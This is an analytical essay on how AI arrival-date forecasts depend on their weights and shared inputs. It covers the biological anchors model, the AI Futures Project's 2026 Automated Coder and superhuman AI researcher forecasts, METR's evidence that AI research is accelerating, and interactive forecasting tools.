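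The balance also depends on the weights staying close to Cotra's. The last two rows come from her remarks about what other people might reasonably believe. She thought 25% for "none of these" could be defensible, and she could see how someone might put the chance of the long horizon or anything needing less compute at only about one in three. The last row gives the rest of that person's probability to the evolution anchor, which moves the median 21 years later. A sceptic about neural networks and an enthusiast could therefore get quite different dates from the same spreadsheet.

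Measurements made since 2020 by the evaluation group METR show that AI systems long ago became able to do most tasks that take people seconds, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the short horizon was not enough for TAI. It also questions whether a horizon of years is necessary, since most human projects don't take that long. Removing the short horizon makes the median five years later, so this change can't explain why Cotra's date now looks too late.

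### Cotra's three versions

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast.

| Version | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 2090 | 60% |
| Best guess | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Aggressive | 45% | 2040 | 90% |

(She rounded the best-guess median to 2050 so as not to suggest too much precision.)

Different weights alone could hardly produce the 50-year gap between the outer medians. In the reconstruction, a median of 2090 would need about 0.8 of the weight on the evolution anchor. A 45% chance by 2036 would need all the weight not assigned to "none of these" on the two anchors that require the least compute. Other inputs must have differed as well. One was the cost of the largest training run in 2025, which was $300 million in the conservative version instead of $1 billion.

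On its own, that change lowers the reconstructed chance by 2036 only from 19% to 16%. The median stays at 2049 because spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP before then in either case. The trends in prices, spending and algorithms could move the date much more. Since the versions change weights and inputs together, their range shows Cotra's overall uncertainty but not how much of it came from the weights.

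### Hobbhahn's rerun

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn reran the biological anchors model after changing every assumption he disagreed with, and the median moved to 2036. His changes are detailed enough to separate those he made to the weights from those he made to other assumptions.

Hobbhahn considered the genome and evolution anchors implausible and cut their weights from 0.10 each to 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. The lifetime anchor rose to 0.10, the short horizon to 0.24, the medium horizon to 0.35 and the long horizon to 0.17.

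The parameters changed in three main ways. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every 1.3 to 1.6 years. The price of computation would halve a little more slowly, every 2.8 years. And a transformative system would need about 30 times less computation per second than Cotra had assumed, so it would use somewhat less than the human brain instead of ten times as much.

The last change is bigger than it sounds because of how the three horizon anchors work. Cotra calculated their training requirement as:

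training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

Here F is the computation the system performs per second of experience, H is the horizon, P is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and K is a constant. P grows in proportion to F, so the computation required for training grows with F to the power 1.8. A system that needs 30 times less computation to run therefore needs about 500 times less to train.

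| Change to the reconstruction | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| Hobbhahn's weights only | 2045 |
| Hobbhahn's parameters only | 2038 |
| Both | 2036 |

The calculation uses 1.45 years for algorithms, the middle of the range. The weights account for four of the 13 years if they change first and two if they change last, so the parameters account for most of the change. Hobbhahn also made an aggressive version, with a weight of 0.40 on the short horizon and a median of 2032. Those weights alone would move the reconstructed median to 2041, a substantial shift but less than half of the way to 2032.

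By December 2023 Hobbhahn thought that even the aggressive version was too slow.

### The error that every anchor shared

Reweighting the anchors can't correct an error in an input they all use, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years amount to progress of about 20% to 40% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts her figure at 30% a year and a later estimate, from Epoch AI's data, at 200%.

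Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition. In 2019, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than AlexNet had needed. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. She warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that measured progress is faster on harder tasks, such as pushing the frontier of AI, and varies about tenfold with difficulty.

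The essay takes its numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with what happened. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. But effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

The medium horizon's 3 × 10^34 FLOP is about 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's 10^23. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches that level in 21 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years and gets there in 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because growth in her model slows as the trends approach their ceilings.

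Faster growth in affordable computation also makes the weights less important, because fast enough growth passes all of the anchors within a few years. The medium and long horizons are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, which is more than six years of growth at the slower rate and less than three and a half at the faster one.

Crox reran Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model rather than the original. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and had a median of 2043. With the updated inputs, Crox got 2030.

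*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. The reconstruction suggests that this is true only if the correction includes the ceilings:

| Algorithmic progress in the reconstruction | Median |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates and ceilings | 2049 |
| 200% a year, with Cotra's ceilings | 2047 |
| Cotra's rates, without ceilings | 2048 |
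| 200% a year, without ceilings | 2036 |

Progress of 200% a year means a threefold gain each year, so five years of it give a factor of 243. That exceeds the spreadsheet's hundredfold cap on the short horizon's gains for the whole century. Removing the ceilings and counting the gains from 2020 to 2025 changes the median to 2033. Progress can't continue at this rate forever, but dates this early only require a ceiling several orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's.

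The essay also suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have caught the problem. Hobbhahn made a related complaint in 2022, that the model was overconfident because it treated the price and algorithm trends as fixed numbers instead of distributions. But a tornado plot would have missed the problem, because it changes one input at a time. Changing the rate alone moved the forecast by two years and changing the ceilings alone moved it by one, so their bars would have been two of the shortest on the chart. Changing both together moved it by 13 years. Saltelli and colleagues describe this weakness of one-at-a-time tests.

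Changing the inputs that the anchors share can also make the date later. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's anchors and weights but replaced other inputs with forecasts from the superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, with that cost doubling every 8.4 years and the price of computation halving every 4.1 years. The median arrival date moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of arrival by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Slower growth in spending was the biggest cause.

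The reconstruction gives 2085 and 18% with the same inputs. This is a better check than the match with Cotra's results, since the width of the bell curves was chosen to fit those results. The superforecasters' figure for the largest training run had proved wrong by 2023, so the later date isn't reliable. It still shows that changing inputs common to all the anchors can move the median by 40 years with no change in the weights.

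### Could someone tune the weights to get a respectable date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method, arguing in part that a model with so many adjustable numbers can produce whatever date its user already finds reasonable. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review on Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI much sooner and had once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

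The charge came up again in a later online exchange between Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to a value he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, but agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions.

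The charge is correct about what is possible with the weights, since anyone who wants a median between 2029 and 2078 can find weights on the six anchors that give it. But there is little sign that Cotra did this. She gave a reason for each weight and mentioned alternatives that would have moved the date. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, she described the estimates as "very much in flux". Her uneven weights also gave almost the same median as equal weights would have.

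The choice of anchors is harder to defend in this way. Equal weights give 2049 only because the list has roughly equal numbers of low-compute and high-compute anchors around the medium horizon. Somebody who dropped the evolution anchor and added a second low-compute one would get an earlier date while keeping the weights equal. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* favors a combined model that would have no such weights, though it would still have parameters.

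Karnofsky argues that critics expect the wrong thing from the method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that much of Yudkowsky's critique confuses the report's estimates of computation with an overall view of when TAI will arrive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics raise but still finds the method useful for putting limits on the date.

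One version of the argument treats the model as a soft upper limit on the arrival date. Epoch AI notes that training one enormous network with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force route to TAI. Researchers may well find a cheaper route first. If even the brute-force route becomes affordable this century, TAI is likely to arrive this century.

The conclusion that TAI is more likely than not this century is much less sensitive to the weights than the median is. In the reconstruction, every anchor has a better than even chance of being affordable by 2100, including evolution at 55%. No set of weights on the six anchors alone can therefore bring the probability of TAI this century below 50%. That would take a weight above about 0.44 on "none of these", with the other weights reduced in proportion. Cotra thought 0.25 was defensible and could not see how anyone would defend 0.50.

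The limit holds much less well when the shared inputs change. With the most pessimistic of the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's weights, Hadshar reports a 31% chance of TAI by 2100. The early end of the forecast has held up worse than the late end, since the model gave less than a 10% chance of TAI by 2030, a year close to the median that Crox got after correcting the inputs to the model's successor.

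## Does agreement between models make the weights unimportant?

If the components of a forecast all give about the same date, no choice of weights can move the combined median far. The AI Futures Project was in this position in August 2026, when three methods of forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) gave nearly the same date. Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier because of evidence that its model had given very little probability.

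### Three ways to set one number

The group's model projects effective compute (computation times the efficiency of the algorithms). AC arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, but nobody knows that level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates it in three ways.

The oldest method uses METR's coding time horizon, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forecaster guesses what horizon AC would require and works out how much effective compute would produce it. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate. He also expected the horizon to double every four months. At that steady rate, AI would meet the lower requirement about 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months. The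 AI Futures Project now sees large weaknesses in this method, because it doesn't know which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the growth in horizons will speed up.

Their favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the full model, the present uplift and its growth rate determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as it becomes more capable, which in turn determines the capability level required for AC.

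The remaining method fits an exponential curve between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it had just reached AC. Revenue at the AI company Anthropic has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the method uses five- to sevenfold to allow for an expected slowdown. At those rates, the next tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. The curve leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and how much computation a company spends on serving customers.

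### The uplift calculation

The authors also give a simple version of the uplift method that anyone can work by hand. If the uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait until AC is:

months until AC = D × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log2(19 / 1), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028.

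The next table changes one of these inputs at a time, using other figures that the authors mention.

| Input | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months, from adjusted survey answers | 15 | November 2027 |
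| Uplift needed 32, from the full model | 25 | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most here because the evidence on it is so mixed. The lower bound, from a study by METR (2026), is probably too low, since many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The survey figure of 4 may well be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic assumptions to infer from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This supports a figure of at least 2, although it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

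If staff exaggerate by always reporting twice the true value of (uplift − 1), the estimated doubling time is still correct, because the earlier and later answers are too high by the same factor. But the estimate of the present level is twice the true value, and correcting it adds one doubling time, or five months, to the wait.

### Why the weights hardly mattered

The group ran each method separately and then mixed the results. It gave uplift the most weight because the level of uplift AC would require is clearer than the time horizon or revenue it would require. Since the three methods gave nearly the same dates, any other weights would have given nearly the same median.

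Models that agree on the median can still disagree about tail probabilities. Two models could both reach 50% in early 2028, while one gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other 65%. Moving all the weight from one to the other would leave the median unchanged but shift the 2030 probability by 25 percentage points. Checking whether models agree therefore requires comparing their whole curves.

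The forecasters also agreed with one another much less than the methods did. These are their final forecasts for AC in August, after personal adjustments to the model's output:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

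If we draw straight lines between these points, an equal mixture of the three people's forecasts has a median around the end of 2028. Changing the weights on the people can move that median anywhere from November 2027 to January 2030, and can move the 90% date by 40 years. All three used the same model and the same three methods, so the weights that mattered were those on each person's parameters and adjustments.

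### How independent were the methods?

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, and took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. The group also got a similar answer by comparing events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. It found that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 75% would put AC in mid-2027, and 60% in early 2028.

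Guessing parameters without looking at the results guards against one kind of bias, but the protection was incomplete. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is longer than the survey evidence suggested to him, partly because he deferred to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

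The surrounding model is a more serious source of dependence. Each method estimates how capable AI must become for AC, but all three use the same projection of effective compute to work out when AI gets there. The group put the ECI at 161 in August, rising by 15 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the three methods had placed AC at 180, 182 and 184 points. At 15 points a year, AC would arrive after 15, 17 and 18 months, so changing the weights could move the date by at most about three months. If progress then doubled to 30 points a year, the waits would be 8, 8 and 9 months. The methods would agree even more closely, but all three original dates would have been seven to nine months too late. The growth rate is a shared input, as algorithmic progress was in biological anchors.

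Some statistics show how little agreement proves in such a case. Suppose each method's date has a typical error (a standard deviation) of s months, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r. Then:

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

typical gap between two methods = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

If s is 12 months and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 7 months, and two methods typically differ by 17 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is 11 months, hardly better than the 12 months of a single method, but two methods typically differ by only 8 months. Close agreement can therefore mean either that the methods are accurate or that they share their errors, and readers can't tell which from the dates alone. Kokotajlo made his forecast only slightly more confident, which seems about right for methods with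 this much in common.

### The evidence of November

On November 5, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

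From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives almost the same figure:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

In August, the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's. Different weights on the three methods could not have raised that chance much. If the 4% describes the weighted mixture, a method with a third of the weight can have given at most 12%, because anything higher would by itself have raised the mixture above 4%.

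The group had made a related choice a year earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. METR's findings suggest that this change went too far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, so signs of the acceleration may have existed even before the August forecasts.

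The November forecasts mostly concern a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the whole group expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

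They used a new set of methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
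| Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported speedups of people's work | Mid-2028 |

These entries range from about 3 to about 20 months after the date of the forecast, so the weights matter more than they did in August, but they still can't easily change the headline result. If each entry counts as a single date, the combined median stays in 2027 unless the self-reported speedups get more than half of the weight.

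Weights can make more difference to how soon in 2027 SAR arrives. The February date comes from filtering the old model's simulations. Few of them showed so much acceleration, so the date depends on a part of the model that had received little attention. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May makes the date later, because the growth since May looks less steep. Someone who distrusts the filter can give it a low weight, which largely removes the influence of the earliest date on the list.

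Evidence this surprising can also justify changing the weights. If what METR found had an 8% chance under one method and a 2% chance under another, updating would move them from equal weights to 0.8 and 0.2, a much larger change than years without TAI can produce. But this update requires knowing what each method predicted and trusting the observation.

### What if METR's estimate is wrong?

The new methods share inputs too. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the November forecasts, and several other methods rely on data from Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) makes a "strong update" towards earlier automation of AI research based on the same assessment, so his agreement with the AI Futures Project does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

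METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. If AI still accounts for 80% of the effect, 1.4 would mean an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well it supports the conclusion.

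Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall AI progress through software alone. Progress also comes from more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Cotra notes that this closely matches the speedup of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

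Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts this explanation after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR ruled out only training compute as a cause. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI assistance. If the two factors are equal and multiply to 1.9, each is about 1.4, well below 1.7.

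Tadepalli also finds the reported speedups implausible. Even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, and the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. That probably understates the total speedup, since GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding assistant, and Tadepalli expects the true value to be higher.

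The difference between 12 and 1.3 matters far more than any choice of weights. Both figures are for research work as a whole, but using them as the coding uplift in Kokotajlo's formula gives a rough sense of scale. The wait until AC is 4 months with 12 and 30 months with 1.3.

Other critics question how to measure capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, correcting for it would make the time-horizon method's date about 20 months later. (The correction would not apply if the forecaster had set the requirement for AC in benchmark terms.) The other August methods do not use time horizons, so the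 correction would not affect them directly. The three methods would then no longer agree, and the weights would matter again.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between these critics and the AI Futures Project, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates was right, but that some people are overreacting and should have moved months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were progressing.

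### Leaving weight for unknown errors

None of these disputes requires a forecaster to predict exactly which assumption will fail, because a catch-all component can cover all of them at once. If it gets a weight of e, F(t) is the combined curve of the listed methods and C(t) is the catch-all's, the forecast becomes:

new F(t) = (1 − e)·F(t) + e·C(t)

Halstead's adjustment in August can be read as giving some weight to a catch-all for unknown errors. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, citing unknown problems and the possibility that unreliable or poorly aligned AI would hold back automation. Putting one seventh of the weight on a catch-all with a 0% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2035 produces these figures, but so does putting one fifth on a catch-all with 20% and 40%. Readers therefore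 can't work out from the two adjusted probabilities how much weight Halstead put on unknown errors. Forecasters who make such a change should ideally state both the weight and what it stands for.

The table below shows the effect of different amounts, using a lognormal distribution fitted to the model's 70% and 90%. This distribution is a bell curve on the logarithm of the waiting time, measured from mid-August 2026. The catch-all here adds no probability of arrival in any year.

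| | No catch-all | 10% catch-all | 20% catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | Early January 2027 | Mid-January 2027 | Late January 2027 |
| Chance before 2028 | 41% | 37% | 33% |
| Median | June 2028 | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| Chance before 2030 | 70% | 63% | 56% |
| 80% chance by | July 2031 | Mid-2034 | Never |
| Chance of arrival after 2034, or never | 10% | 19% | 28% |

A 10% catch-all moves the median by only four months but almost doubles the chance that AC takes until 2035 or longer. A 20% catch-all moves the median by ten months, and the curve never quite reaches 80%. The early dates barely change. With one seventh of the weight on the catch-all, the fitted curve has a median of December 2028, a month before Halstead's published median. Halstead's 90% date is 2050 rather than "never", so the adjustment evidently allowed for a slow arrival.

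Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for unknown errors, and had some experience to support this. An earlier version of the model had put the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC, in December 2028. He had chosen 2030 instead, and in August he still thought that looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller correction this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

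The November evidence then showed an error in the opposite direction. Unknown mistakes can make a model's forecast too late as well as too early, and a catch-all that only delays arrival covers only forecasts that are too early. If half of a 20% catch-all goes to arrival before 2028 and the other half to no arrival at all, the median in the fitted example stays at June 2028. The chance of arrival before 2028 is 43%, compared with 33% when the whole catch-all delays arrival, and the chance that AC does not arrive before 2035 is still 18%.

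## What can a reader test with the interactive tools?

Readers who would choose different weights or inputs can rerun several of these forecasts with their own numbers. Most of the available tools let readers change the parameters inside one model, and only two of those below were built to let them change the weights on different models.

### What a user can change

Epoch AI's 2023 review has the most direct test of weights. Users can weight the five explicit models and, separately, the five judgment-based forecasts, and the tool calculates a new average for each group. They have to combine the two groups by hand. An equal mixture of Epoch AI's two published averages gives a 42% chance of TAI by 2050, a 71% chance by 2100 and a median of about 2060. In June 2026 the page still had its headings for entering weights, but a reader who commented on Epoch AI's announcement could not get the tool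 to work in Chrome or Safari. Epoch AI also published a notebook that does the same calculation and is probably the safer choice.

Cotra's biological anchors model is a Python notebook in which users can change both the weights on the anchors and the parameters. The research organisation Ought connected it to Elicit, its forecasting platform. Cotra explained that this was meant to let users see other people's forecasts for the parameters. In 2020 Elicit helped forecasters build distributions and track their beliefs, but by 2022 Ought was describing it as an AI research assistant for literature reviews, so the forecasting link may no longer work.

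Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* let readers adjust only its parameters. According to its update log, the controls were removed on March 5, 2024, although a post from that May still described them as working. The code is still available.

The AI Futures Model website lets users set parameters and choose among the three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 guide to the site mentions no control for changing the weights on those methods. A user can get a mixture by running each method separately, noting its probability for a given year and averaging the results. The group's separate uplift app has only the three inputs of the simple uplift formula.

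Newer tools mostly add parameters or policies. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model with an online sandbox where users can combine technical assumptions with policy interventions. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a similar tool for Davidson's successor to biological anchors. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automating AI research would accelerate software progress, rather than an arrival date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provides the newest forecasting notebook.

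| Tool | Weights | Parameters | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's review | Yes, within each group | No | Headings still on the page in June; notebook available |
| Cotra's notebook | Yes, on the anchors | Yes | Elicit has moved on to other work |
| Direct Approach | No | Yes, in the code | Web controls disabled |
| AI Futures Model | Choice of one method at a time | Yes | Promoted by its authors in August |
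| Uplift app | No | Three | Promoted by its authors in August |
| METR's notebook | No | Eight | Published in February |

### A session with the weights

A reader of Epoch AI's review who trusts biological anchors a little more than the staff did might raise that model's weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and leave the others at 0.28, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.03. The tool is designed to then average the five fitted curves and display the chance of TAI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the dates by which that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

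With biological anchors set to 0.60, the five weights add up to 1.10. If a tool divides each weight by the total, biological anchors ends up at about 0.55, and the chance by 2100 is 53.5% using the review's tabulated probabilities. If the tool keeps the 0.60 and shrinks the other four weights to fit, the chance is 56.4%. The starting figure was 51%, so the first method produces less than half the change the reader asked for. The reader can't notice this unless the tool shows the new weights.

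### A session with the parameters

The Direct Approach treats AI as transformative once it can write scientific papers that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. Two of its inputs are especially uncertain. One is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the judge should need to read before spotting the AI. The other is the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge would.

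For each simulated future, the model draws a value for every input, calculates how much computation TAI would require, and finds the first year in which spending, hardware and better algorithms together make that much computation affordable. The chance of TAI by a given year is the share of simulated futures in which the required computation has become affordable by then.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes a session from 2024. The default median was 2033, and the table shows the results when the researchers changed one of the two inputs at a time. The middle column gives the amount of text that a perfect judge would need, which is the midpoint of the text requirement divided by the midpoint of the slowdown factor.

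| Setting | Text a perfect judge would need (tokens) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 390 | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 940 | 2039 |
| Ten times more text required | 3,900 | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 6,700 | 2076 |

The two inputs affect the forecast through the same ratio. A better human judge and a stricter standard both require the machine to imitate scientists more closely, which takes more computation. A user who finds that both controls matter has therefore tested the same assumption twice.

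Changes toward earlier dates moved the median much less, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could get was 2025. By default, the model takes into account that the largest training run at the time, about 10^25 FLOP, had not produced TAI, which limits how early the median can be. The controls also stalled when the researchers entered values too far from the defaults.

One important input had no control: the model's scaling law, a formula for how a language model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Epoch AI had found problems in the published version and estimated a new one. When Convergence Analysis put the new version into a copy of the notebook, the median moved from 2054 to 2044. The original 2054 median was itself 21 years later than the website's, probably because the notebook and website used different default inputs and calculated the required computation differently.

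### A model small enough to check by hand

METR's notebook simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the notebook, objected that one parameter in the larger model could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier.

The notebook forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. If f is the automated share, C the computing power, S the efficiency of the software and E the effective compute at which half of the work is automated, then:

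f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

The exponent v measures how readily extra capability turns into automation. The notebook assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, and that AI had automated 25% to 50% of the work by January 2026. At first, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.

At the middle of both ranges, the automated share is 37.5% and 1/v is 2.85. The ratio on the left starts at 0.6 and has to reach 99, a 165-fold increase. It grows by a factor of 13^(1/2.85), or about 2.5, each year, so it reaches 99 after 5.7 years, around September 2031. Changing 1/v to 1.5 moves the date to the end of 2028, and changing it to 4.2 moves the date to the spring of 2034.

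This rough calculation keeps growth constant. The notebook also accounts for automation speeding up research, ideas getting harder to find and computing power growing more slowly after 2029, and its median is 2032. Its sensitivity chart also shows large effects from 1/v and from how quickly ideas get harder to find, and modest effects from the other parameters.

The chart improves on an ordinary one-at-a-time test by drawing all the other parameters at random while it moves one through its range, so the result doesn't depend on a single set of base values. It can't show what happens when two parameters are extreme together. This matters for late dates because METR notes that dates after 2036 would generally require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

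### Putting the tournament's forecasts into the Direct Approach

A reader can also use a tool to test whether people's forecasts are consistent with each other. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) enters forecasts from the 2022 existential risk tournament into the Direct Approach model wherever a tournament question was similar to one of the model's inputs.

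| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in algorithms (factors of ten) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Resulting median | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
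| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by progress in algorithms. The starting cost hardly mattered.

A survey after the tournament asked the same groups directly for the chance of TAI by 2070. The superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts said 16%, compared with 53% and 65% from the model. Limiting the exercise to people who answered the survey changed the model's figures by only about one percentage point, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different people.

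Perhaps the forecasters gave the model very little weight. If a group's direct answer is a mixture, with a weight of w on the model and the rest on other views that give a probability of R, then for the superforecasters:

3.75% = w × 53% + (1 − w) × R

R can't be below zero, so w can't be more than 3.75 / 53, or about 7%. For the experts, the limit is 16 / 65, or about 25%. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar think the forecasters would very likely reject the model's assumptions, which fits these low limits.

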